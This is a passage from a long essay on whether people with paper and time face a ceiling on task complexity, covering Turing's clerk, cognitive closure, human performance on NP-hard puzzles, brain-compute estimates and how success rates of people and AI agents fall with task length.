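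A result from logic makes the case for splitting more general. Any rule that turns a fixed number of yes-or-no facts into a yes-or-no answer can be built from one small operation, NAND, which takes two facts and gives "no" if both are true and "yes" otherwise. Each use relates only three things, the two facts and the result, which is within most adults' capacity. The same holds for rules about numbers and words, since people can write these as strings of yes-or-no digits. So for a person with paper, no such rule is too complex merely because it has too many variables, though the number of steps can grow without limit.

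There are at least three replies to this. The first is that some tasks have deadlines. Splitting replaces one hard step with many easy ones, and an interpreter or a pilot may not have time for them. Faloon's difficulty with lists presented quickly shows that even a very well-practised method of getting round the limit can fail when there is too little time.

Another is that splitting may produce the right answer without understanding. A person could do the 31 subtractions for a five-way interaction correctly without knowing what the result means for growing plants. If the task was to understand the interaction, it is arguably not done. We test understanding by asking questions, and it seems the person could work out the answer to any particular question in small steps too. But part of understanding something is knowing which questions to ask, and it is less clear how to split that.

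The third reply, which seems the strongest, is that someone has to find the steps. Andrews and colleagues studied this kind of planning with the Tower of London, a puzzle in which a player moves coloured discs one at a time between three poles to reach a target arrangement. At the start, a yellow disc sits on a white one on the left pole, and a blue disc sits on a black one on the right. If the target has the black disc on top of the blue one on the middle pole, the player moves blue and then black, and each move makes sense on its own.

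Now suppose the target has white on the middle pole and yellow at the bottom of the left pole. Yellow is already on the correct pole, but the player has to move it to the right-hand pole, move white to the middle and then bring yellow back. The first move takes yellow off its correct pole and helps only because of the two moves that follow. Andrews and colleagues calculated that planning this sequence means relating four variables, even after some chunking. They gave puzzles of this kind to 83 people with an average age of 66, about half of whom had had a stroke, and the number of variables predicted well how hard people found each puzzle.

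Even here, a person who can't plan ahead could use a notebook to try one move after another, writing down each arrangement and how they got there, until they reached the target. They would never have to think more than one move ahead. There are only 360 ways to stack four discs on three poles, and fewer if the poles are short. With ten discs there are about 240 million, and going through them all at one a second, without sleep, would take more than seven years.

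## Whether a person with pen and paper could in principle do any task

Someone with plenty of paper and a rule for what to do next can solve a disc puzzle without a plan, by writing down every arrangement. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing worked out how much a person could do this way. The main argument that people with paper have no ceiling starts from his answer.

### Turing's clerk

In *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) used the word "computer" to mean a person. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), many thousands of people in Turing's time did calculations by rote for businesses, governments and research establishments. Turing broke their work into steps so small that it is hard to imagine dividing them further.

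Turing's clerk works on paper divided into squares, like a child's arithmetic book, though Turing simplified the paper to one long strip. At any moment the clerk can see only a few squares and is in one of a limited number of "states of mind". The symbols in those squares and the clerk's state of mind determine the next step, in which the clerk may change a symbol, look at a nearby square or enter a different state of mind. Turing based these limits on those of the human mind, since memory is limited and people can't take in long strings of symbols at once. For example, nobody can tell at a glance whether 9999999999999999 and 999999999999999 are the same number.

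To work out whether the staircase light with 20 switches is on, the clerk needs only two states of mind, "even" and "odd". Suppose the strip has a 1 for each switch that is up and a 0 for each that is down. The clerk starts in "even", changes state on seeing a 1 but not on seeing a 0, and moves one square to the right each time. If the clerk is in "odd" at the first blank square, the light is on. The same rules would work for a million switches.

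The clerk doesn't even have to remember a state of mind. Turing pointed out that they could do one step, leave a note explaining how to continue, then go away and forget about it. The note only has to include instructions for doing the next step and writing the next note. Presumably someone else could follow the note, so the work could continue after the clerk dies.

Turing then described machines that work as the clerk does, and showed how to write out the rules of any such machine as a string of symbols. One of them, the universal machine, reads this string from its own strip and does whatever the other machine would have done. The universal machine's own rules never change. The argument for no ceiling follows in five steps:

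1. Turing's machines do only what a clerk can do: read a symbol, change it, move along the strip and go on to the next rule.
2. The universal machine can run the program of any other machine.
3. A person who follows the universal machine's rules can therefore run any program, given enough paper and time.
4. Modern digital computers are faster, but they can't compute anything that the universal machine can't.
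5. So no computation that a computer can do is too complex for a person with enough paper and time.

The argument above needs only the claim that a person can do what a machine does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, this is easy to establish, because a machine's program is itself a list of instructions that a person can follow. People often cite the Church-Turing thesis in support of the argument, but the thesis is the converse, that a machine can carry out any method a person can follow by rote, without insight or ingenuity. Nobody can strictly prove the thesis, because "method" is an informal idea, though the logician Alonzo Church independently arrived at an equivalent definition.

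Turing also proved that some tasks are beyond both the clerk and the machine. His machines print the digits of a number. Some keep printing forever, while others get stuck and never print another digit. Suppose there were a method for telling from any machine's rules whether it would get stuck. Someone could then build a machine, H, that goes through every possible set of rules in order and uses the method to reject the ones that get stuck. H works out and prints the first digit of the first accepted machine, the second digit of the second, and so on. Each stage comes to an end, so H never gets stuck. But eventually H reaches its own rules, which it has to accept. If they are the 50th set to pass, H can't work out its own 50th digit without first working out that same digit, so it gets stuck. This is a contradiction, so no such method exists.

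This is a ceiling for computers as well as clerks, and extra speed or memory would not raise it. It rules out only a single method that works in every case. Turing thought that, as far as anyone then knew, people might be able to settle any given number of cases, but would keep needing essentially new methods to settle more.

### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, makes a stronger claim in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. He calls people "universal explainers", who can in principle understand anything that any being could. According to a review on the website Fourmilab, they might do so by continually proposing and criticising explanations, or by building tools that help. If Deutsch is right, no alien or machine could have an explanation that people could never follow. The essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* quotes his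 conclusion that "there can be only one type of person".

Deutsch defended this in an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argued that each part of the brain affects the rest only through electrical signals and chemicals, so an artificial device that computed the right signals and chemical changes could replace it. Someone who lacked an ability, even the ability to feel love, could gain it from such a device. Minds could then differ only in memory and speed, and Deutsch thinks technology can extend both. He concluded that people and artificial general intelligence would have the same range. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, disputed that people can extend the brain's memory and speed at will.

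Even if Deutsch is right about this, a brain with artificial parts is very different from a person with a pencil. The tools in the Fourmilab review include computers and perhaps "our own intellectually transcendent descendents". If those count as tools, people would be universal explainers even if everyone alive could understand only fairly simple explanations, as long as they could build something that understood more complex ones without such a low limit. That may be a reason for optimism about civilisation, but we learn little from it about which explanations a person could follow.

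Deutsch's own history also suggests that the right kind of brain isn't enough. In a review of the book for Times Higher Education, the physicist Michael Berry (2011) notes that Deutsch thinks the potential for unlimited creativity has arisen only once, through a process that began in the Enlightenment. People had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before the Enlightenment.

Explaining also differs from computing because it depends mostly on insight, which Turing's clerk doesn't need. Deutsch can reply that if thinking is a kind of computation, some program produces insight, and a person with enough paper could run it. However, running the program might not give the person that insight.

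### The clerk who doesn't understand

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. Like Turing's clerk, he follows rules for producing symbols in response to other symbols, and he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding the conversation.

Searle used this "Chinese room" to argue that a computer can't understand a language merely by running a program. Many critics reply that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rulebook and notes, but they agree with Searle that the man himself doesn't understand. The dispute therefore matters less for human ability than for computers. If the rulebook held the program of a mind far more capable than any person's, the man could write out its discoveries and still have no idea what they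 were.

Whether a person who answers questions by following a rulebook has performed the task depends on the standard for success. He has answered the questions without understanding them. He carries out every step by hand, but he contributes no more of the thinking than someone who presses the keys of a calculator. Whoever wrote the rulebook seems to deserve most of the credit. So the universal machine may show that people can do any computation only in the sense that a person with a computer can.

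The man in the room would also need far longer than a lifetime. A language model with 100 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) typically does about 200 billion multiplications and additions for each word or part of a word it produces. A person doing one per second without sleep would take more than 6,000 years to produce the first word or part of a word.

### Thoughts that people may be unable to have

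Several philosophers think that people can't understand some things, no matter how much time they have. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people haven't solved yet but could, from mysteries, which they never will. One of his examples is a rat in a maze that it must solve by turning at each prime-numbered junction. More practice wouldn't help, because the rat can't form the idea of a prime number. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this limit "epistemic boundedness" and argued that a mind whose built-in structure determines which concepts it can form will be unable to think some thoughts.

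Colin McGinn has developed the view furthest, under the name "cognitive closure". A mind is closed to a property of the world if its ways of forming concepts can never lead to a grasp of that property. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, give three conditions for closure. First, the obstacle must lie in the mind. Our inability to observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, because it comes from our location, and a cleverer being in the same place would do no better. Second, the obstacle must be one of principle, not a lack of time, interest or money. Third, it must be complete, so that people could never arrive at a true theory of the property.

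McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. He believes this question has an ordinary scientific answer, but that people can no more reach it than a dog can learn about electrons. His other examples include free will, the self and meaning. One of his arguments is that people understand things by breaking them into simple elements and finding the laws by which these combine. He thinks this method fails for consciousness because conscious states aren't combinations of the brain's components in that sense. If he is right, splitting the problem into steps, which gets people past most of the limits of working memory, would not help them solve it.

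The philosopher Nick Bostrom applied a similar idea to machines in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He distinguishes a mind that is only much faster than a person's from a "quality superintelligence", which is at least as fast as a person's mind and vastly smarter. He supports the distinction by comparing people with other animals. Chimpanzees presumably couldn't do physics even with an extra thousand years, because slow thinking isn't what stops them. Some minds could surpass ours in the same way. Bostrom adds that people might still achieve indirectly whatever such a mind could, by building one.

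The limits of other animals suggest that humans have limits too, but don't prove it. A person can learn to follow any written rule, and as far as we know no other animal can. If that ability makes a mind universal, as Deutsch believes, then people have crossed a threshold that rats and chimpanzees haven't, and those animals' limits are poor evidence about ours. But being able to follow rules doesn't guarantee that someone can form the right concepts, as the man in the Chinese room illustrates. Fodor's argument is about concepts, so pointing to our ability to follow rules doesn't refute it.

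### Having a theory without grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry object that McGinn confuses representational closure, where people can never produce the true theory, with psychological closure, where they can never grasp it intuitively. He claims the first but argues only for the second. For instance, he writes that the link between brain and consciousness seems miraculous, is "numbingly difficult to make sense of" and makes the head spin. These descriptions of how people feel about a problem don't show that no scientist could ever solve it.

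Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the sun goes round the earth, makes intuitive sense to almost anyone, but it is false. More importantly for McGinn's argument, people can have a true theory that they don't intuitively grasp. In quantum mechanics a particle can be in two places at once, and perhaps nobody will ever be able to picture this, but physicists can use Schrödinger's equation to describe accurately how particles behave. Mathematicians likewise calculate with infinity while struggling to imagine infinite space. McGinn himself accepts that people have access to the most counterintuitive theories in physics, so he can't consistently treat bafflement as proof of closure.

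Vlerick and Boudry also suspect that some of McGinn's mysteries are badly posed questions. For example, if there are no eternal souls, nobody will discover how one enters a mortal body. Intuition can also change, since the ideas that the earth moves and that invisible organisms can kill people once seemed as absurd as quantum mechanics does now.

This seems a good reply to McGinn, but a limited one. Vlerick and Boudry acknowledge that they have shown only that McGinn's argument fails, not that the human mind is open to everything. They also allow that people may never grasp some true theories. People could still use such a theory to predict the result of an experiment, but failing to grasp it could seriously hinder tasks that depend on a feel for the subject, such as guessing which experiment to try next. Proofs that computers can check but nobody can follow raise the same difficulty.

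### Is human intelligence general?

Two leading AI researchers argued publicly about a version of this question in December 2025. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He argued that people are highly specialised and only imagine themselves to be general. He gave chess as an example, saying "We suck" because people don't have enough memory or speed to explore the tree of possible moves. He had made the same point in an earlier talk in Paris, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, where he called the term "artificial general intelligence" a misnomer.

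Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports both sides. Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent in the problems it learns from. But he argued that a general system could in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and that brains and AI models are both approximately Turing machines. The chess champion Magnus Carlsen may not play perfectly with a finite memory and limited time, but Hassabis found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess at all.

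LeCun answered on X that the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He agreed that a trained person with an endless supply of pens and paper could compute anything a Turing machine can, but said that people are horribly inefficient at the vast majority of computational problems. So neither he nor Hassabis rejects the in-principle argument. Chess, for example, has a finite number of positions, so a person with unlimited paper could eventually work out the best move in each. LeCun was talking about what people can do with limited resources, while Hassabis was mostly talking about what they could do without those limits.

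A simple count supports LeCun. Fifty yes-or-no facts can be combined in about a million billion ways, and a rule has to assign an answer to each combination. Almost all possible rules have no description much shorter than the full list of answers, which nobody could read in a lifetime, so people can use only a tiny fraction of the possible rules. But this doesn't show that people need the rest. The rule for a staircase light with 50 switches is one of the few with a short description, and the same may be true of most rules that anyone has a reason to care about. Hassabis's examples, science and the 747, suggest that people do well on at least some of the problems that matter to them.

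### Where the program comes from

If a program can produce the result of a task, a person with unlimited paper and time could in principle produce it too, however many variables or steps are involved. But this argument doesn't cover tasks that involve more than computing. A biologist, for example, can't find out by calculation alone what a new drug does to the liver.

The argument also doesn't explain how the person gets the program. This is less of a problem if the person has unlimited time and a rule for recognising success. Turing described a machine that finds every provable formula in a system of logic, one after another. A person who did the same would eventually find a proof of any provable statement without needing any insight. But if the statement had no proof, the person might search forever without finding that out, because Turing showed that there is no general method for determining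 which statements are provable.

Scientific theories are harder, because there is no such rule for recognising a true one. Someone who wrote out every possible string of letters in order would eventually write down any theory that fits on a page, including the true theory of consciousness if it is short enough. They would also write down a vast number of false ones, and would have to test the theories against the world to find the true ones. Even the writing is hopeless in practice, because the number of 1,000-letter strings has more than 1,400 digits. At one string a second, a person who started with the shortest would not finish the seven-letter strings in a lifetime.

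## How people do on problems whose cost explodes with size

In the disc puzzle, the number of arrangements grows much faster than the number of discs. Many practical problems are like this, including planning delivery routes and drawing up timetables. They are complex in the sense that solving them takes many elementary operations.

### How the cost grows

The work in long multiplication grows moderately as the numbers get longer. Going from 10-digit to 20-digit numbers raises the number of single-digit multiplications from 100 to 400.

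In the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities, the number of possible trips grows far faster. Starting from one of 10 cities, the salesman has nine choices for the first stop, eight for the second and so on, which gives 9 × 8 × … × 1 = 362,880 possible orders. This counts every round trip twice, once in each direction, so there are 181,440 different trips. With 20 cities, the same calculation gives about 61 million billion trips, or 335 billion times as many.

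MacGregor, Ormerod and Chronicle (2000), in *A model of human performance on the travelling salesperson problem*, imagine a computer that checks 1,000 tours a second. It would get through 10 cities in three minutes, but 20 cities would take it about 1.9 million years. (They give almost 4 million, apparently because they didn't halve the number of tours.)

In the early 1960s, Michael Held and Richard Karp found a better method, which builds up from small groups of cities. If two partial routes from home pass through the same cities and end at the same place, any route that can complete one can complete the other, so only the shorter is worth keeping. For 20 cities, this takes about 45 million additions and nearly as many comparisons, which a person could do in about three years at one a second without sleep. But each extra city more than doubles the work, so for 30 cities the additions alone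 would take almost 3,500 years.

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve them grows with their size. A problem is in the class P if some method always solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size, such as the square. Multiplication is in P. The class NP contains yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked that quickly, even if finding one is slow. For example, the question of whether a map has a tour shorter than 500 km is in NP because checking a tour only requires adding up its length. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Finding the shortest tour is NP-hard, and no known method is fast in every case.

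That label describes a problem's worst cases, and many cases are easier. If all the cities lie on a circle, for instance, the shortest tour follows the circle. In 1986, according to MacGregor and colleagues, a computer found the shortest tour of 2,392 cities in 27 hours.

### Drawing short tours

People are good at the travelling salesman problem when they can see the map. In 1996, James MacGregor and Thomas Ormerod gave 45 people maps with 10 cities and another 20 people maps with 20, and asked them to draw the shortest tour they could within five minutes. MacGregor and colleagues report that the average tour was 3.8% longer than the best one for the six new 10-city maps, and 6.3% longer for the 20-city maps. Always going to the nearest unvisited city gave tours that were 6.0% and 11.5% longer than the best. Only 11 of the 455 tours people drew had crossing lines, which always make a tour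 on a flat map longer than necessary.

*A Model of Fast Human Performance on a Computationally Hard Problem* (Best, 2005) describes a repeat experiment in which people couldn't take back a move. Their tours on the 1996 maps were 2.7% and 8.2% too long. They spent about 1.5 seconds on each move and hardly improved with practice.

Twenty cities is still a small map. *Human Performance on Visually Presented Traveling Salesperson Problems* (Dry, Lee and colleagues, 2006) is more telling because it tested maps of up to 120 cities. Forty people each drew one tour at every size from 10 to 120 cities, in steps of 10. They worked on a computer with no time limit, could undo any line, and learned after each map how much longer their tour was than the best known one. This excess rose with the number of cities at first, then levelled off at around 11% beyond 70 cities.

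The time people took rose roughly in proportion to the number of cities. On the best-fitting line, a 10-city map took about 23 seconds and a 120-city map about three and a half minutes. Some of this time was spent drawing, so the researchers subtracted the time five other people took to trace finished tours as fast as they could. That left about one second per city for deciding. A curve in which time grows slightly faster than the number of cities fitted about as well, but one in which time grows with the square of that number fitted far worse.

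The number of tours through 120 cities has 197 digits, so people must be ignoring almost all of them, probably by relying on vision. Dry and colleagues suggest that people see nearby dots as clusters and then look for a short way to connect them. In MacGregor and colleagues' model, people start with the outline a rubber band would make around the outermost cities, then pull it in to include the inner ones. Best found signs of both, with a rough overall plan followed by a search among the next few cities. Vision may therefore get people around the limit of about four variables, but only for problems that someone can draw.

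### Packing a knapsack

The knapsack problem is also NP-hard, and people seem much worse at it. Given items with different weights and values, they have to find the most valuable set that stays within a weight limit. Suppose the limit is 10 kg and the items are a 6 kg one worth $66 and two 5 kg ones worth $50 each. The obvious rule is to start with the item worth most per kilogram. This selects the 6 kg item, at $11 per kilogram, and leaves no room for the others. The best choice is the two 5 kg items, which are worth $100 together.

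In *How Humans Solve Complex Problems*, Murawski and Bossaerts (2016) gave 20 people eight such problems, with two attempts at each and up to four minutes per attempt. Each problem had 10 or 12 items, according to *Not so smart?*, which later used the same eight. The computer added up the weights and values, so participants only had to choose the items. They found the best set in 37% of attempts, ranging from 74% on the easiest problem to under 3% on the hardest.

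People succeeded less often on problems where the obvious rule failed more badly. Murawski and Bossaerts measured how badly it failed by the smallest number of items a person would have to choose by trial and error before the rule could correctly fill the rest of the knapsack. In the example above the number is one, because once a 5 kg item is in, the 6 kg item no longer fits and the rule picks the other 5 kg item. People also rarely took out a wrong item they had put in early, so a poor start tended to spoil the whole attempt.

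Many of the people who found the best set don't seem to have known it was the best, since 31% of those who found it on their first attempt failed to find it on their second. In problems of this kind, anyone can check that a set is worth $100, but knowing that no other set is worth more requires ruling out all the others.

The results are weak evidence of what the participants could have done with more time. The problems had 1,381 possible full knapsacks on average. Someone with a list of them could check them all in just under four hours, at ten seconds each, and be sure of the answer. The participants tried about 14 and usually stopped before their four minutes were up. So even the hardest problems were above the ceiling only for people working quickly and without aids, and at least one participant quickly found the answer to each problem.

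### Good answers and exact ones

Most of the apparent disagreement between the two sets of experiments comes from the standard for success. The researchers judged tours by how close they came to the shortest one and knapsacks by whether they were exactly right. People's knapsacks were worth 97.4% of the best possible value on average, compared with 85.3% for knapsacks filled at random. People came slightly closer to the best value on the problems they solved least often. Tours of more than 70 cities were about 11% too long on average, so presumably hardly anyone found the shortest one.

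Franco, Doroc and colleagues (2022), in *Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance*, provide a more direct test because they asked for exact answers about tours too. They showed 23 people 72 maps of 20 cities and gave them up to 40 seconds for each to say whether a tour within a stated length existed. If the length limit is generous, a roughly drawn tour is enough to prove the answer is yes, and if it is far too short, the answer is clearly no. The hard cases are in between, where about half of all random maps have a short enough tour, and computers also take longest on these.

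People were right 85% of the time overall, but they did worse on hard maps despite spending longer on them. In a statistical model, the odds of a right answer were about one-eighth as high on hard maps as on easy ones. Someone who was right 95% of the time on easy maps would be right only about 70% of the time on hard ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The gap between the limit and the length of the shortest tour accounted for 74% of the differences in accuracy between maps.

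Franco and colleagues found the same pattern in two other tasks. In one, 24 people had to say whether some setting of five switches would light every bulb on a screen, where each bulb needed at least one of three switches in the right position. The researchers limited people to 20 clicks to discourage them from trying all 32 settings. The odds of a right answer were about five times lower on the hard cases. In the other task, from the group's 2021 study, people had 25 seconds to say whether any selection from six items could reach a target value within a weight limit. The odds were about four times lower on the hard cases. The three tasks involve logic, maps and arithmetic, so the drop is unlikely to come from a weakness in just one skill.

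*People Efficiently Explore the Solution Space* (Acuña and Parada, 2010) offers two reasons why people still find such short tours: few cases of an NP-hard problem are actually hard, and good rules of thumb concentrate on the parts of an answer most likely to need improving. This explanation doesn't apply to every problem, because for some NP-hard problems even finding an answer close to the best is NP-hard. Yadav, Hsu and colleagues (2022) gave participants several tasks that differed in how hard it is to get close to the best answer, and found that people's performance matched the theory.

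An NP-hard problem is a serious obstacle to people mainly when they need an exact answer or when good approximate solutions are also hard to find. For example, a safe opens only with the exact combination, but a delivery company can still use a route that is 11% longer than the shortest one.

### Does thought have to be tractable?

If limits on computation restrict what people can do, they should also restrict which theories of the mind can be true. In the 2008 article *The Tractable Cognition Thesis*, the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argues that the mind's abilities must consist of computations that are feasible with limited time and resources. On this view, a theory is wrong if it implies that people perform an infeasible computation every time they recognise a face or plan a trip.

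A problem is usually considered feasible if it belongs to the class P, but van Rooij considers this too strict because it could rule out true theories. She proposes a wider class, "fixed-parameter tractable" problems, in which computing time may grow very fast with some feature of the problem as long as it grows moderately with overall size. In the travelling salesman problem, one such feature is the number of cities inside the outline formed by the outermost cities. There is an exact method whose computing time grows very fast with the number of inner cities but only in proportion to the total, so on a map of 100 cities with five inside, the fast growth applies only to those five. People may benefit from the same feature, since difficulty in the 1996 experiments depended on the number of inner cities and not on the total.

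Van Rooij, Wright and Wareham (2012), in *Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations*, argue that a theory that requires infeasible computation can't be rescued by the common objection that people use rules of thumb instead of computing exact answers. If people use a rule that often misses the best answer, then a theory in which they find that answer misdescribes what they do, and its supporters should change it. Murawski and Bossaerts make a similar complaint about economists, who often assume that people can pick the option they like best from any finite set, however large.

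The evidence is also mixed. *Tractability and the computational mind* reviews several cases that don't fit the hypothesis that the mind is limited to P but do fit van Rooij's wider class. In one case of social reasoning, though, how hard people found the problems didn't match their computational difficulty at all.

Another reason to be careful about deriving a ceiling from the thesis is that classes like P describe how the number of steps grows as problems become ever larger, while people face problems of a particular size. A person can use a method whose steps double with every added item if there are only five items, but a method whose steps grow with the hundredth power of the size is useless even for two. The thesis may well be right about how the mind works in general, but we can't use it to predict the size at which a person will fail.

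### The computation in one lifetime

A more direct approach is to estimate how much computation a brain can do. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. He measured computation in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Of the four kinds of evidence he considered, he gave most weight to estimates of what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its abilities. These suggested that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second would be enough. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ (a million billion) would suffice, and put the chance that a computer would need more than 10²¹ at under 10%.

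These figures are for a computer with the right software, which may be very hard to write. They don't count anything the brain literally does, and a cleverly designed program might need far fewer operations. Carlsmith calls them back-of-the-envelope calculations and says there is no consensus in neuroscience.

At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a human brain would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations in 80 years (about 2.5 billion seconds), including those during sleep. The Fugaku supercomputer, which Carlsmith puts at about 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second, could perform as many in 73 days.

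The estimates vary enormously, but this makes little difference for problems where the computation they require explodes with size. The table gives the largest map for which someone could check every tour if they devoted a lifetime's computation to it and each tour took only one operation. The first row is for a person who deliberately checks one tour a second.

| Operations per second | Total in 80 years | Largest map (cities) |
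|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 13 |
| 10¹³ | 2.5 × 10²² | 24 |
| 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 25 |
| 10¹⁷ | 2.5 × 10²⁶ | 27 |
| 10²¹ | 2.5 × 10³⁰ | 29 |

A brain a million times more powerful than Carlsmith's central estimate could handle only four more cities. For the same reason, a longer life or a faster mind would barely raise the ceiling on tasks like this, but a better method can raise it a lot.

If a person can do only a finite amount of computation in a lifetime, some tasks require more than any one person can do. Economists have used estimates like Carlsmith's to argue that human tasks have a maximum complexity. The limit for most tasks must be far below the totals in the table, because nobody can use the parts of the brain that handle sight or balance to check tours. Someone working through a method on paper is closer to the first row.

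It is much harder to show that a particular task requires more than a lifetime's computation, because we would have to show that every possible method would take too much, including methods nobody has thought of. For example, we don't know whether designing a particular medicine would take 10²⁰ operations or 10³⁰.

The total also leaves out work that other people have done. Someone who learns Held and Karp's method in an afternoon doesn't have to repeat the research that led to it. A person may therefore be able to finish a task that would have taken many lifetimes from scratch.

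## Why success falls as tasks get longer

Held and Karp's method takes about 45 million additions to find the shortest tour of 20 cities, and a mistake in any of them could give the wrong tour. So a person with the right method and plenty of time may still fail, because a longer task gives them more chances to make a mistake.

### How small errors add up

Suppose someone gets each step of a task right 99% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of getting two steps right is 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, and the chance of getting n steps right is 0.99ⁿ. This falls to half after 69 steps and to about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 steps.

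Suppose a person makes a mistake on one step in 100, but checks every step and catches 90% of their mistakes. Only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, so their chance of completing a task correctly falls to half at about 690 steps. A second check that caught 90% of the remaining mistakes would raise this to about 6,900 steps, but people often miss a mistake twice for the same reason. If the person had to succeed 99% of the time instead of half the time, they could do only one step without checking, or ten with one check.

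Checking helps even more if it saves the work done so far. Multiplying two 100-digit numbers on paper takes 100 rows of 100 small multiplications. Someone who gets one in 1,000 wrong would get all 10,000 right about once in 22,000 attempts, so if they checked only the final answer, they would have to start again thousands of times. If they check each row as they finish it, they only have to redo the rows that are wrong. Each row comes out right about 90% of the time, so the corrections add only about 11% to the work.

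No check is perfect. Casting out nines, an old method that compares sums of digits, misses about one random mistake in nine. Someone who used it on each row would get all 100 rows right about 31% of the time, which is still thousands of times as often as without it.

### Constant hazard and half-lives

Most tasks don't consist of equal steps, so the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) uses time instead of steps in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* In his model, an agent has the same chance of failing, called the hazard, in each minute of work. A minute of work is the amount a person would do in a minute. A constant hazard gives each agent a half-life, like that of a radioactive atom. If the half-life is h, the chance of completing a task of length t is (1/2)^(t/h).

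Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. Someone with a half-life of one hour would complete half of all one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks. This explains why someone who can do one day's work can't always do two. If they have a 50% chance of finishing one day's work, they have only a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

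The model also predicts how much shorter tasks must be for an agent to succeed more often. An agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life, and 99% of the time on tasks about one-seventieth as long, which matches the one step and 69 steps above. Ord tested the model on METR's data about AI systems. The best system at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded half the time on 59-minute tasks and 80% of the time on 15-minute tasks. The model predicts 19 minutes for the 80% success rate, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

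The people in METR's data succeeded on long tasks more often than they would have if the hazard were constant. They succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks. Ord compares the 20% figure with a prediction of 6.25%, but his rule that doubling a task's length squares the chance of success gives 0.4%. The gap is therefore much larger than he suggests.

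One explanation is that people correct their mistakes. Someone who makes a mistake in the second hour of a 12-hour task may notice it in the fifth and fix it. They lose time, but the mistake doesn't ruin the result.

Ord points out that a mixture of people could produce the same pattern even if nobody corrected any mistakes. Suppose half of a group has a half-life of one hour and the other half has a half-life of eight hours. Then 71% of the group succeed on one-hour tasks and 25% succeed on eight-hour tasks, nearly all of them from the more able half. If everyone shared a constant hazard that gave 71% success at one hour, only 6% would succeed at eight hours. A mixture of easier and harder tasks has a similar effect.

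These explanations are hard to tell apart. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) cites an analysis by Gus Hamilton that fitted a curve in which the hazard can rise or fall during a task. The best fit for people had a steeply falling hazard. On that curve, someone who succeeds half the time on 1.5-hour tasks would succeed about 22% of the time on 12-hour tasks. The hazard also appeared to fall for AI systems, and Ord has since abandoned the idea that theirs is constant. But Zhao proves that any falling-hazard curve of this kind could also come from tasks that each have a constant hazard, if some tasks are harder than others. Such a curve therefore can't show that people become less likely to fail as they get further into a task.

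Zhao also tested an assumption of Ord's model, that a step is equally hard in short and long tasks. An AI model had to work through a chain of simple sums, each using the previous answer. When the chain had 24 steps, the model got all of them right in 697 of 800 runs. When the same 24 steps were the first half of a 48-step chain, it got all 24 right in only 573 of 800 runs. Most of the difference seems to have come from the model having to read a longer list of numbers. A second model showed the same effect, and two further experiments with new chains confirmed it for the first model. The same experiment would work on people, who might also lose their place more often in a longer list.

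### How METR measures the length of a task

The data behind this debate come from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The paper introduced the time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that an agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. It is meant to track AI systems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes these systems' abilities as getting harder to measure.

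Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly in software. The 66 shortest take one to 30 seconds, such as picking out which of four files is likely to contain a password. Another 97 take from a minute to 30 hours. In one, which takes about 56 minutes, people have to work out from examples the rules for converting data from one format to another, then write a program that does it. The remaining seven are research problems in machine learning, each with a fixed length of eight hours. The suite has since grown to about 230 tasks, according to METR (2026).

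METR measures how long a task takes by paying skilled people to attempt it, typically about four times per task according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4) = 2 hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. METR prefers the geometric mean because a few very slow attempts affect it less. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks that had no usable human times.

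Kwa and colleagues then fit a curve to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half. If β is 1, an agent succeeds on a quarter of tasks three times as long as its horizon, compared with an eighth under a constant hazard.

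The same formula gives a horizon for any other success rate, but the data can't support very high ones. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result greatly.

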